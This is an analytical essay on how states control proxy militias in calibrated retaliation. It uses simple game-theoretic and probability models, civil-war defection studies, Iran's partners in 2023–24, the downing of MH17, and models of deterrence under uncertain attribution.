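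The need to respond quickly makes it even harder to choose a proxy. A sponsor can screen a group through years of training, but a government that has just lost a radar station wants to respond within days or weeks. It has to use groups it has already armed, perhaps for quite different purposes. A group that passed the screening may also have changed since. The Arab League, for example, set up the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1964 and oversaw its mandate, leadership and structure, but the organisation later acted independently under Yasser Arafat.

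### A model of control

A small model with invented numbers, not taken from any of the works cited, illustrates how these aims combine with a sponsor's orders. Let *h* be the harm an attack does, on a scale where 2 is a wrecked radar station with a few casualties and 8 is a barracks full of dead soldiers. Let *s* be the harm the sponsor orders, and *b* the harm the proxy would choose on its own. Let *L* be the strength of the sponsor's control, defined as the chance that it detects disobedience times the severity of the punishment it can impose.

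The proxy chooses *h* to make this sum as small as possible:

(h − b)² + L(h − s)²

The left-hand term is the proxy's loss from departing from its own wishes. The right-hand term is what it expects to lose by departing from the order. Squaring makes small departures cheap and large ones expensive. Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero gives 2(h − b) + 2L(h − s) = 0, and therefore:

h = (b + L s) / (1 + L)

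The harm is a weighted average of what the proxy wants and what the sponsor ordered, with a weight of 1 on the proxy's preference and *L* on the order. If the proxy prefers 8, the sponsor orders 2, and *L* is 2, the harm is (8 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 4, twice what the sponsor ordered.

An experienced sponsor might allow for this by ordering less harm than it wants. The table shows how much harm the same proxy does when the sponsor orders 2 and when it orders none.

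| Strength of control (L) | Harm if the sponsor orders 2 | Harm if the sponsor orders 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

With *L* at 2, even an order of zero produces a harm of 2.7. This sponsor cannot get a harm of 2 from this proxy, whatever it orders, unless *L* is at least 3. More generally, *L* has to be at least b/t − 1, where *t* is the harm the sponsor wants. Milder retaliation therefore requires more control, and a target of 1 would require an *L* of at least 7.

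The sponsor does better with a less violent partner. If *b* is 3 and *L* is still 2, an order of 1.5 produces exactly 2. Choosing the right group can therefore make up for weak control, which is one reason it matters so much that a sponsor often cannot tell what a group is like.

The sponsor also needs to know *b* to work out how much less to order than it wants. Suppose *L* is 4 and the sponsor believes that *b* is 8. It orders 0.5, expecting a harm of (8 + 2) / 5 = 2. If *b* is really 13, the harm is 3, and if *b* is really 3, the harm is 1. The harm differs from what the sponsor expected by the error in its estimate of *b* divided by 1 + *L*, so for a given error, only stronger control reduces the difference.

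The model puts all harm on one scale, so it cannot represent a proxy that hits an embassy instead of a radar station but kills no more people than the sponsor wanted. It assumes that the proxy understands the order and does exactly the harm it intends. It also covers only a single attack. A proxy that receives a series of orders will notice that its sponsor asks for less harm than it wants, and will start to adjust for this.

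### What secrecy costs

A sponsor can raise *L* by putting its own officers beside the fighters, by giving precise written orders, and by punishing disobedience where other groups can see it. Each of these also leaves evidence that the sponsor was in charge.

A written order can set out the exact limits of a retaliatory strike, but it can also be intercepted. A sponsor that wants deniability therefore prefers to send spoken instructions through intermediaries, and the limits can become unclear along the way. If the message that reaches the militia is "make them pay for the radar station", the commander can fire at a barracks and maintain that he obeyed. The sponsor cannot easily punish him because it has no proof that he disobeyed. Officers posted with the fighters can catch disobedience early, but they risk capture.

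Public punishment also has a drawback for the sponsor, because it exposes the sponsor's power over the proxy. In January 2009 Rwanda arrested Laurent Nkunda, the leader of a Congolese Tutsi rebel group, after reports of extensive abuses by his forces. Salehyan treats the arrest as a notable case of a sponsor disciplining its proxy. The arrest also showed how much power Rwanda had over him.

Punishing a proxy is too dangerous for some sponsors. Roberts (2018) concludes in *Unruly Proxies*, a Stanford University thesis, that states keep supporting groups that threaten their interests when the relationship is public, the group is popular at home, and it is strong enough to retaliate against the state. Pakistan's experience with Jaish shows how dangerous a group can be after a sponsor tries to rein it in. By releasing the leaders so soon, the government may also have taught other militants that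 its punishments were mild.

Withdrawing money and other support may wear down a proxy's campaign over months, but it does little to prevent one attack by a group that already has its drones. Violence is cheap, and Berkowitz cites an estimate that al-Qaida spent about half a million dollars on the attacks of 11 September 2001. But he argues that illegal groups struggle to find the money, training and expertise for a long campaign without help.

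Two methods of supervision expose the sponsor less. It can rely on what Salehyan, borrowing from studies of the US Congress, calls "fire alarms", meaning civilians, journalists and human rights groups who report what the fighters do. This costs nothing and requires no officers, but the reports come after the attack, too late to prevent a single act of retaliation. A sponsor can also back several groups at once, so that each has an interest in reporting the others' misconduct. But this creates the rivalry that makes groups bolder, and Popovic's finding about wars with several rebel groups suggests that this drawback may be serious.

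The groups that offer a sponsor the most deniability may also be the hardest to supervise. In *Agents of Destruction*, Byman and Kreps (2010) applied principal-agent theory to state-sponsored terrorism, using Iran's sponsorship of Hezbollah, Syria's of Palestinian groups, and the Taliban's of al-Qaida. According to Berkowitz's account of their argument, terrorist groups attract sponsors partly because they work in secret. But a group that is good at hiding from the adversary's intelligence services can presumably hide a good deal from its sponsor's as well.

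The model gives a rough idea of how much control a sponsor loses through secrecy. Suppose the sponsor has a 0.5 chance of detecting disobedience and can impose a punishment of severity 4, so that *L* is 2 and an order of 2 produces a harm of 4. If it withdraws its officers, the chance of detection halves, *L* falls to 1 and the harm rises to 5. If it also punishes only in private, the severity halves, *L* falls to 0.5 and the harm rises to 6. Because *L* is the chance of detection multiplied by the severity of punishment, these two modest concessions to secrecy remove three quarters of the sponsor's control.

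A sponsor that understood all this might still choose a level of control that leads to more harm than it wants. Suppose it wants a harm of 2, and its loss is the squared distance between the actual harm and 2, plus 8 for every unit of control *L*, because control brings exposure. Suppose also that it always orders zero, to get the lowest harm it can. With no control its loss is 36. With *L* at 1 the harm is 4 and the loss is 12, and with *L* at 3 the harm is 2 but the loss is 24. The sponsor's best choice is an *L* of 1, even though the harm is then twice what it wanted. As long as exposure adds to its loss, the sponsor will choose less control than it would need to eliminate the overshoot.

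States do seem to consider the consequences of exposure. *Delegating Terror* (Berkowitz, 2018) found that between 1970 and 2008, states were more likely to sponsor terrorism when weakening the target would bring large strategic benefits and when the risks to their reputation abroad and their support at home were low. This shows that fear of exposure affects the decision to sponsor. It does not show that sponsors also loosen their supervision for that reason, but a government that cared about exposure when it took on a proxy would probably still care about it afterwards.

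Byman and Kreps point out that an adversary can exploit the weaknesses in these relationships. Doing so could backfire if the adversary fears that the proxy will go further than the sponsor ordered. Killing or driving away the sponsor's officers may weaken the proxy, but it also removes the people most likely to tell it to stop.

### Evidence from civil wars

Most of the statistical evidence about disobedient proxies concerns rebels in civil wars. In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) combined new data on foreign support for rebel groups with data on deliberate violence against civilians. They argued that foreign money makes a group less dependent on local goodwill, and so gives it less reason to treat civilians well. They expected the effect to depend on the sponsors, with democracies and states with strong human rights lobbies caring more about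 atrocities and doing more to prevent them. They also expected that a group with several sponsors would be harder for any one of them to restrain.

The study's most notable finding was strong evidence that a sponsor's characteristics influence how the group behaves. This is moderately encouraging for a calibrated response, because a sponsor that cares about a particular kind of harm can apparently affect how much of it a proxy causes, at least over the course of a war. The finding also implies that some overshoot comes from indifference, because a government that does not mind civilian deaths has no reason to use its control to prevent them.

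Popovic studied the sponsor's problem more directly, using 1,225 yearly observations of 188 pairings of a sponsor and a rebel group from 108 conflicts between 1968 and 2012. He left out relationships that lasted only a year or were merely alleged. He then searched press archives, leaked diplomatic cables, books and reports for cases in which a group disobeyed its sponsor or broke with it, which he calls *defection*, and found 100. In 54 of them, which Popovic calls mild, the group kept the relationship going but disobeyed, for example by refusing to carry out operations or to accept a ceasefire that the sponsor supported. In the other 46, which were severe, the group stopped fighting, made its own truce, joined the enemy or attacked the sponsor.

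Popovic tested whether a group's organisation affected its chance of defection. In a centralised group, a strong leader or council gives the orders and the lower ranks decide only how to carry them out. In a decentralised group, commanders in different areas modify the orders they receive. In a factionalised group, rival leaders compete and often ignore the central leadership. Popovic used a multilevel logistic regression, which estimates how several characteristics affect the chance of an event and accounts for the relationship between observations of the same pairing. For an otherwise typical group, the estimated chance of defection in a given year was 5% if it was centralised, 9% if decentralised and 21% if factionalised.

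The average sponsorship in the data lasted about five and a half years, so the yearly risks accumulate. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one defection within five years would be about 23% for a centralised group, 38% for a decentralised one and 69% for a factionalised one. The journal article *Fragile Proxies* (Popovic, 2017) also reports that less centralised groups are more likely to defect, as are groups with less formal rules and structures.

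Military training from the sponsor lowered the odds of defection by a little over 40%. This fits the idea that trainers supervise and instil discipline, though sponsors may also prefer to train groups they already trust. Shared ideology made no difference. Popovic cautions that groups can adopt a political programme to attract a sponsor, so his measure may not reflect real conviction.

The odds of defection were about two and a half times as high when proxies shared an ethnicity with their sponsor, although Salehyan had expected shared ethnicity to make proxies more reliable. Popovic suggests that when people in the sponsoring state sympathise with their ethnic kin, the rebels come to believe that support will continue whatever they do. In the model's terms, the chance of detection may be high, but the proxy does not expect to be punished.

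Having several state sponsors did not affect defection either. This finding and the expectation that groups with several sponsors abuse civilians more can both be right, because abuse counts as defection only if a sponsor objects to it. A group with several sponsors may commit abuses that none of them cares enough about to forbid.

Popovic calls his dataset imperfect, and two of its features matter for proxies that carry out retaliation. He generally counted an act as defection only if the sponsor showed dissatisfaction, unless the group openly denounced the sponsor, attacked it or deserted. A sponsor that values deniability will often keep quiet about a disobedient proxy, because complaining would admit the connection, so the data probably miss more disobedience in the relationships that sponsors most want to hide. His measure of organisation also relied largely on published accounts. A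 researcher who reads about commanders defying their leader and their sponsor in the same month may classify the group as factionalised partly because it defected, which would make the effect of organisation on defection look larger than it is.

### How far the findings carry over to retaliation

The groups in these studies were fighting their own governments, usually for years, whereas a proxy that retaliates for its sponsor attacks a foreign state, perhaps once. Hacker groups do not appear in the data, which cover only groups in conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

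The studies measure whether groups are loyal, but a loyal group can still ruin a calibrated response by doing more harm than its sponsor ordered. Neither of Popovic's categories of defection includes this. A militia that attacks at the base and on the night its sponsor chose, but kills thirty people instead of three, has not defected by his definitions. Nujaba's refusal to stop attacking after Tower 22 would count as mild defection, but the drone strike itself might not count as defection at all.

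Organisation also seems to matter less for mild defection, in which a group disobeys but keeps its sponsor. This is the kind of disobedience that most resembles overshoot. When Popovic analysed mild and severe defection separately, each step towards a more centralised structure cut the odds of severe defection by nearly two thirds but the odds of mild defection by only about one third. Support from movements abroad, such as diasporas or foreign militants, mattered more for mild defection. Groups that had it were about four times as likely to defect mildly, since they can risk disobeying a sponsor when they have other support.

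Sponsors of rebels can also tolerate more disobedience than a government trying to send a measured signal. If the aim is to weaken a neighbour over ten years, a few excessive raids may not matter much, and some sponsors will welcome them. A 5% yearly chance of defection may be low for a rebel group, but it is a poor guide to the chance that a particular attack goes too far.

The direction of these effects can be applied to retaliation with some caution. Nothing about retaliation suggests that a group whose commanders ignore their leader would obey its sponsor better when attacking a foreign base, or that rivalry between militias would matter less. By this reasoning, a sponsor that retaliates through an umbrella of competing groups takes a bigger risk than one that uses a single disciplined organisation, even if each group under the umbrella is well run. Popovic also found that groups facing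 a government with a larger army were less likely to defect. If the same held for proxies attacking a great power, fear of the adversary would help the sponsor keep control, but that situation is very different from the ones he tested.

### Iran and its partners

Iran's partners offer a rough comparison of different proxies under the same sponsor. The evidence comes mainly from American intelligence in early 2024, and unnamed officials made much of it public.

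Iran had the least control over the largest attack, the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. US agencies assessed that Iranian leaders neither orchestrated it nor knew of it beforehand, according to USIP, although Iran had backed Hamas for decades. Hamas therefore had no order to disobey. In the model's terms, Iran's control over the decision was close to zero, because a sponsor cannot threaten to punish a plan it does not know about. The agencies thought that the war and Iran's support for Hamas could still further weaken Iran's efforts to improve its international standing and attract foreign investment.

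Officials told Bertrand and Lillis that, of the groups that then joined the campaign, Iran had the least operational control over the Houthis. Iran had given them weapons, some intelligence support and monitoring systems that helped them attack ships. This help let the Houthis do more harm but gave Iran no say in which ships they hit. The attacks hurt countries that Iran did not want to hurt. Two Chinese state-owned shipping companies diverted dozens of vessels, at extra cost, and India, whose crews and cargoes had come under attack, sent warships to the Arabian Sea. One US official saw growing concern in Tehran about the "lack of specificity" in the Houthis' targeting. This was overshoot in kind, because the problem for Iran was more whose ships suffered than how many.

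Washington tried to use that concern by pressing Tehran through the United Nations and China, but the Houthis kept firing. Pressure on a sponsor can restrain a proxy only to the extent that the sponsor controls it, and Tehran apparently had little control over the Houthis.

Officials believed that Iran had much more influence over the militias in Iraq and Syria than over the Houthis, yet those militias carried out the Tower 22 strike. Iran's degree of control over its partners did not predict which one would do it the most damage with the United States that winter.

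The White House had said that it did not want a direct war with Iran, so American officials who stressed how loosely Iran controlled its partners were also making the case for not bombing it. Other Americans in the same CNN report took a harder view, including a US military official in the region who thought Iran was "quite happy with how things are going". The intelligence agencies wrote in one passage of their March 2024 assessment that Tehran was "orchestrating" attacks from Lebanon to the Red Sea, and in another that Iran had "encouraged and enabled" its partners' strikes. The weaker wording fits the other evidence better, since Iran would probably not have aimed the Houthis' attacks at Chinese and Indian trade if it had been orchestrating them.

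Iran had a firmer hold on the Iraqi and Syrian militias than on the Houthis, so American intelligence and military officials often treated the militias' behaviour as a better guide to Iranian policy. When a militia attack did more harm than Tehran wanted, it was therefore easier to mistake for Tehran's decision than a similar Houthi attack.

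## How error and repetition push a limited campaign past its limit

The deaths at Tower 22 may have resulted from disobedience or from bad luck. The crew may have done what militias had done many times before, and this time people died. The model of control does not account for bad luck, but even a militia that obeyed every order would sometimes miss its target, or hit it at a time when the strike did more harm than intended.

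### Where the harm comes from when the proxy obeys

Suppose the sponsor orders the militia to harass the adversary by sending a drone at its radar station every few days, enough to wear down the crews without killing anyone. Even if the militia sincerely tries to comply, whether anyone dies depends on the weapon, the aim, the defences, and where people are when the drone lands. The militia has some control over the weapon and the aim, but the adversary determines most of the rest, often without considering the militia. If the heating fails in one hut and six technicians move their beds into the store beside the antenna, a drone aimed at the antenna may kill them.

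An attack kills someone only if the drone gets past the defences, then comes down where people are, and then kills at least one of them. The chance *p* of a fatal attack is the product of the chances of these three steps. With invented values of 20%, 10% and 30%, *p* is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%. If the defences at one site are so poor that 80% of drones get through, *p* there is 2.4%, four times as high, although the militia has changed nothing. Tower 22, with its missed radar contact, was such a site.

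Averages hide this risk. On the model's scale of harm, a barracks full of dead soldiers is an 8. Suppose the sponsor wants a harm of 1, and that 994 attacks in every 1,000 do exactly that while the other six do 8. The average is 1.04, and a sponsor that looked only at the average would think its control was nearly perfect. For an actual harm *H* and a target *t*, the expected squared error has two parts:

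E[(H − t)²] = (E[H] − t)² + Var(H)

The left-hand part, the gap between the average harm and the target level, is about 0.002 here. The right-hand part, the variance of individual attacks around their average, is about 0.29. Making the proxy more obedient mainly closes the gap in the average and does little to reduce the variance, unless the sponsor also uses its control to choose the weapon and what to attack. In RAND's terms, the six bad attacks are accidental escalation for both the sponsor and the proxy.

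### The risk over a whole campaign

If an attack has a chance *p* of killing someone, it has a chance 1 − p of killing no one. If the attacks are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row kill no one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one fatal attack is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One of the roughly 165 attacks in the Pentagon's count killed Americans, so the natural estimate of *p* is 1/165, or about 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of at least one fatal attack is about 11% over 20 attacks, 46% over 100 and 63% over 165. The chance passes 50% at the 115th attack.

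A single event provides very little information about *p*, however. The usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.02% to 3.3%. One fatal attack in 165 would be surprisingly many at the lower end and surprisingly few at the upper end. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| Number of attacks | If p is 0.02% | If p is 0.6% | If p is 3.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.4% | 11% | 49% |
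| 100 | 2% | 46% | 97% |
| 165 | 3% | 63% | over 99% |

Before 28 January, the sponsor knew even less. It had seen roughly 160 attacks without an American death, but a run of that length only rules out, with 95% confidence, a *p* above about 1.9%. If *p* had been 1.9%, another 50 attacks, about a month's worth at the campaign's average pace, would have had a 60% chance of killing an American. The injuries were a better warning, because they showed that some weapons were reaching places where people were.

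A sponsor could use the formula to limit the number of attacks. If it will accept a 10% chance of a fatal attack during the campaign and *p* is 0.6%, the limit is 17 attacks, which the Iraqi militias launched in about eleven days on average. If *p* is 3.3%, the limit is three, and if *p* is 0.02%, it is more than 500. The sponsor can count attacks and order the militia to stop after the seventeenth, but it has no good way of knowing which of these limits is right.

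It may be reasonable for the sponsor to continue. Suppose each harmless attack is worth 1 to the sponsor and a fatal one is worth −100. Continuing then benefits the sponsor on average as long as *p*, the probability that an attack is fatal, is below about 1%. The estimate of 0.6% favours continuing, but the interval extends well beyond 1%, so the sponsor cannot tell whether it would benefit on average. Even if it would, continuing is a poor fit for a calibrated response, because the sponsor wanted to inflict a known and moderate harm, and each attack instead carries a small chance of a large one.

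A sponsor that weighs each attack separately also sees no reason to stop until one goes wrong, because the next attack carries the same 0.6% risk as the last one, which went well. But for any *p* above zero, the chance of at least one fatal attack approaches 100% as *n* grows, so a policy of continuing until something goes wrong will eventually kill someone. Iran called for a halt only after the soldiers at Tower 22 were dead.

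### Why the attacks are not independent

The formula treats attacks as independent events with the same odds. Real campaigns differ in at least two ways, which have different effects on the result.

The chance that an attack kills someone, *p*, changes over time. Crews learn which approaches work, defenders learn to take cover, and either side may bring in new equipment. When *p* varies, the chance of at least one fatal attack is 1 minus the product of each attack's chance of killing no one. Suppose the first 150 attacks each have a *p* of 0.3%, and the militia then turns to heavier weapons, so that the last 15 each have a *p* of 3%. The first 150 together carry a 36% chance of a death and the last 15 carry 37%, so a short escalation can be as dangerous as all the attacks before it. The Iraqi campaign had a phase a little like this. The militias fired ballistic missiles at Al Asad eight days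 before the Tower 22 strike, although a drone killed the soldiers at Tower 22.

Second, attacks share causes. A base without proper air defences is exposed to every drone until someone supplies them. Suppose the defences are equally likely to be good, so that *p* is 0.1% for every attack, or poor, so that it is 1.1%. The average is still 0.6%, but the chance of at least one fatal attack in 100 is 38%, lower than the 45% given by the formula for independent attacks. The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same after a first death. In this example, a death within those 100 attacks raises the chance that the defences are poor from 50% to 88%, so the sponsor should expect later attacks to be more dangerous than it had thought.

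A more basic objection to using a single *p* for the Iraqi campaign is that it combines attacks made with different intentions. If some crews were aiming to kill, as Lord thought, a sponsor that read the low death rate as proof of a careful proxy would have misunderstood its own campaign.

### What better guidance changes

Small drones with satellite navigation have given militias an accuracy that their unguided rockets lacked. This accuracy helps a sponsor that wants limited harm if the crew is trying to spare people, but makes matters worse if the crew is trying to kill them.

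A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how large the difference is. Soldiers sleep in a hut with a radius of 10 metres, 100 metres from an empty fuel tank. The weapon's errors follow a bell curve in each direction, and their standard deviation measures how widely the shots scatter. The table gives the chance that one shot lands on the hut when the crew aims at the tank and when it aims at the hut.

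| Scatter of the weapon | Crew aims at the tank | Crew aims at the hut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 m | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 100 m | 0.30% | 0.5% |
| 70 m | 0.37% | 1% |
| 50 m | 0.27% | 2% |
| 20 m | practically zero | 12% |
| 5 m | practically zero | 86% |

With the crudest weapon, the crew's intention hardly matters, and both crews hit the hut about once in 900 shots or a little more often. With the best weapon, whether the hut is hit depends almost entirely on intention. At some accuracies in between, a modest improvement makes even the well-meaning crew more dangerous, because its shots now cluster in the right part of the base but are not accurate enough to stay off the hut. A sponsor that replaces very crude rockets with slightly better ones may therefore raise *p* while trying to lower it.

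Better drones also change more than accuracy. A drone that flies low or follows a returning aircraft in gets past the defences more often, which raises *p* for any crew whose shots can land near people. A larger warhead kills over a wider area, which offsets some of the gain from better guidance. Accurate weapons give the proxy more control over the toll and leave less to chance. A sponsor should want that if its proxy is disciplined, but if the proxy prefers more violence than the sponsor does, the sponsor may have been unknowingly relying on inaccuracy to keep the toll down.

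Guidance also does nothing for a crew that has mistaken what it is aiming at.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. The missile worked as designed and hit the aircraft its crew had fired at.

Russia was then backing armed separatists who had declared a "Donetsk People's Republic" (DPR) on Ukrainian territory. The District Court of The Hague describes the weapon's short stay in Ukraine in its *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022). On 16 July the separatists suffered heavy losses, partly because they could not adequately defend themselves against air strikes. That night, DPR fighters brought a Buk launcher, a tracked vehicle that carries anti-aircraft missiles and its own radar, across the border from Russia. They moved it to a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi,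 where it shot down MH17 on the afternoon of 17 July. By the next morning, DPR commanders had sent it back towards Russia to hide what had happened.

The court concluded that the crew fired deliberately, because the firing procedure was too long for an accident or an impulse, but mistakenly believed the aircraft was military. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), set out the Dutch government's explanation of the mistake. A Buk launcher normally works with a command post and a separate radar vehicle, in a group of eleven vehicles. When the launcher works alone, its radar can identify its own side's military aircraft as friends but marks everything else, including airliners, as a foe. The European Court accepted that a launcher working alone could not tell civil from military aircraft, and found that Russia had taken no measures to identify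 targets accurately, according to its press release, *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025).

The choice of weapon mattered more here than repetition. According to the Dutch government, the separatists' earlier shoulder-fired missiles reached about 6 kilometres. Ukraine had closed the airspace up to about 10 kilometres, and airliners kept flying above that, where the old missiles could not have hit them even by mistake. The Buk could hit targets at 24 kilometres. The separatists had already shot down several Ukrainian aircraft without hitting an airliner, but estimating *p* from that record would have revealed nothing about the new weapon. It killed 298 civilians within a day of its arrival. The sponsor can therefore reduce the risk of its worst outcome by withholding weapons whose errors it could not tolerate, though a proxy that is losing, as the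 separatists were that week, will ask for those weapons.

The case is an imperfect example of a proxy's mistake. It arose from air defence in a continuing war, and Russia was not answering an attack on itself. More importantly, no court has established who fired. The European court concluded that it must have been a member of either the Russian crew or the DPR, and did not choose between them because it held Russia responsible for both. The Dutch government argued that the crew must have been Russian, since the separatists had no trained specialists and training takes years. Just Security, an online law journal, reports that the Hague court also assumed a Russian crew, though the judges said they could not establish from the file what the crew did, who ordered the launch or why. If Russian soldiers fired, the sponsor's own troops made the mistake, and the case would show that regular forces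 can also cause harm their government did not intend.

The courts established much more about Russia's relationship with the DPR than about the launch. The Hague judges found that Russia had "overall control" of the DPR from mid-May 2014, which in the law of war means that it directed the group closely enough to make the group's fight an international conflict. The evidence included money, weapons, training, joint military planning and influence over senior appointments. Alexander Borodai, the DPR's prime minister, said in an intercepted call that Moscow's decision to appoint him had surprised him. The European court added that Russia had effective control over the launch site when the missile was fired, and that it had supplied the launcher in direct response to the separatists' request.

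Yet overall control did not mean that Moscow commanded every act. In early July, according to an intercepted call, Moscow did not want the separatists to give up the city of Sloviansk. The help they needed did not come, and their military commander, Igor Girkin, withdrew anyway. The evidence did not prove that Girkin knew the Buk was available before it fired. The judges convicted him because he had the authority to decide on its use and accepted such uses. They also convicted two of his subordinates for organising its transport and guard, acquitted a fourth defendant, and sentenced the three convicted men to life imprisonment in their absence.

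Russia has always denied involvement but has still faced legal consequences. ICAO (2025), the United Nations aviation agency, announced in May 2025 that its council had voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under air law. According to ASIL, the American Society of International Law, Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. The weapon had been in a field for less than a day eleven years earlier.

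## How the adversary interprets and answers a proxy's attack

Courts and agencies took between eight and eleven years to assign responsibility for the downing of Flight MH17. A government whose soldiers have just died usually decides on a reprisal within days, with far less evidence.

### Who did it, who ordered it and what they intended

Evidence about who carried out an attack is mostly physical, such as wreckage, radar tracks, a launch site or a server's address, but it can still mislead. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a series of break-ins to US military computers in 1998, when Washington was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The intrusions came through Abu Dhabi, investigators blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team there. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

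To find out who ordered an attack, the adversary needs evidence of communications between sponsor and proxy, which the sponsor tries to hide. The sponsor may also not have ordered that specific attack. For example, a sponsor that told a militia in October to harass foreign bases has neither ordered nor forbidden a particular drone strike in January.

The sponsor's intent is even harder to determine, because the same deaths and wreckage can result whether the proxy obeyed an order to kill, ignored an order to limit the harm, or obeyed that order and had bad luck. Even an intercepted order may be too vague to show how much harm the sponsor intended. The sponsor's denial doesn't help, because a sponsor that wanted the deaths would deny it too.

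An illustration with invented numbers shows how far a single death can move a careful observer. Suppose the adversary thinks there is a 20% chance that the sponsor now wants deaths, and an 80% chance that it still wants limited harm. An attack has a 50% chance of killing someone under the lethal policy and a 10% chance under the limited one. Then an attack kills a soldier. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sponsor wants deaths becomes:

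(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 = 56%

The adversary now thinks it more likely than not that the sponsor has turned to killing, although the sponsor may have changed nothing.

This calculation leaves out disobedience. The next one splits the 80% into two cases, one where the proxy shares the sponsor's wish to limit harm and one where it wants deaths and ignores the sponsor's orders.

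| What is going on | Before the attack | Chance of a death | After one death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor wants deaths | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| Sponsor wants limited harm, proxy wants deaths | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Both want limited harm | 50% | 10% | 17% |

The adversary can now be fairly sure that somebody wanted to kill, since the first two rows add up to 83%. But it has learned nothing about whether that was the sponsor or the proxy. A death was equally likely in both cases, so the odds between them are still two to three, as they were before the attack. The adversary can only tell which it was from other evidence, such as an intercepted reprimand or a sudden halt to the attacks.

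The adversary should also count the attacks that killed nobody. Suppose each attack has a 3% chance of killing someone if the sponsor wants deaths and a 0.6% chance if it does not. After 100 attacks that kill nobody, an initial 20% probability that the sponsor wants deaths falls to about 2%, and a death on the next attack raises it only to about 10%. This calculation holds only if the sponsor's policy has stayed the same, because earlier attacks reveal little about a decision made last week. Three days before the Tower 22 strike, Kataib Hezbollah had announced that it would widen its attacks, which gave Washington a reason to suspect a change.

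### Deterrence when blame is uncertain

Baliga and colleagues built a model of a defender who cannot be sure who attacked her. At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal that makes some of them more likely culprits than others, and decides whom to hit. An attacker gains *x*, an amount only he knows, from attacking, and loses 1 if the defender hits him. The defender suffers a loss from any attack. She gains *y* from hitting the guilty party, for instance by building a reputation or satisfying public anger, but loses 1 − *y* from hitting an innocent one.

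If β is her belief that a suspect is guilty, she hits him when:

β > 1 − y

She needs to be more than 50% sure when *y* is 0.5, so the 56% in the first illustration would be enough. If *y* were 0.25, she would need 75% and would hold back.

An attacker, for his part, attacks when *x* is greater than the extra risk of punishment that attacking brings:

x > Σ (π − π₀) r

The sum runs over all the signals the defender might see. For each one, π is its probability if he attacks, π₀ its probability if nobody does, and *r* the chance that the defender hits him after seeing it. He runs the risk of being hit because of a false alarm whether or not he attacks, so that risk does not deter him.

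The main result is that when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. After any attack, the defender suspects him more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. The defender can therefore treat deterring each opponent as a separate problem only if attribution is perfect.

Better attribution does not always reduce attacks. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees signs of an attack from North Korean servers, which might be a false alarm. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the times it can, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of such signals. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they find in a quarter of its attacks. When they find the code, the United States always retaliates. When they don't, it retaliates only a third of the time, because a real North Korean attack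 might well have contained the code. North Korea now attacks a third of the times it can, up from a quarter.

These attackers act independently and choose their attacks deliberately, so the model has no sponsor, no proxy and no accidents. Applying it to cases where a sponsor's control is in doubt is an inference, but a natural one if the two suspects are a sponsor that gives orders and a militia that sometimes acts on its own. The militia's unordered attacks then give the sponsor cover for ordered ones. Suppose the adversary cannot tell the two apart, and hits the sponsor only if it thinks the chance that the sponsor ordered the latest attack is above 40%. If the militia attacks three times a month on its own, the sponsor can order two more attacks without passing 40%. If the militia attacks nine times a month, the sponsor can order six.

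If the adversary is known to intercept some of the sponsor's orders, it will be more likely to think the militia acted on its own when it has intercepted no order for an attack. The sponsor therefore has reason to send its orders by courier to avoid interception.

In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. This is good advice for an adversary that can identify the militia but not the sponsor's part in the attack, as long as it can accept leaving the sponsor unpunished.

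### Whom to hit

The adversary can hit the proxy, the sponsor's officers abroad, or the sponsor's own territory. Hitting the proxy carries the least risk of war and requires the adversary to know only who carried out the attack. But the sponsor loses little, and the deaths of the proxy's fighters make its commanders harder to restrain next time.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always reduces attacks, but giving her a milder one can increase them. When she is unsure who is guilty, she is tempted to use the milder one, and attackers know it. For the sponsor, a strike on the militia alone is a mild option of this kind, so an adversary that always has it available may seldom do anything the sponsor fears.

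An adversary can punish the sponsor without attacking its territory by striking its officers abroad. In February 2024 the United States did this and also struck the militias, but it did not attack Iranian territory. Attacking the sponsor's territory is the most painful reprisal and the most likely to start a war, and the sponsor may not have ordered the proxy's attack.

Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues examine the danger of punishing the wrong state in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*. They distinguish sponsors, which help a terrorist group, from hosts, which have one on their territory and want to be rid of it. They let *p* be the group's chance of achieving its aims without outside influence, and *b*, between 1 and 2, the capacity of the state where it is based. A sponsor raises the group's chance to bp and a host reduces it to p/b. If the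 victim imposes sanctions, these become (b − 1)p and p/(b − 1). With *p* at 0.3 and *b* at 1.5, sanctions on a sponsor cut the group's chance from 45% to 15%. Sanctions on a host raise it from 20% to 60%, because the host can no longer afford to police the group.

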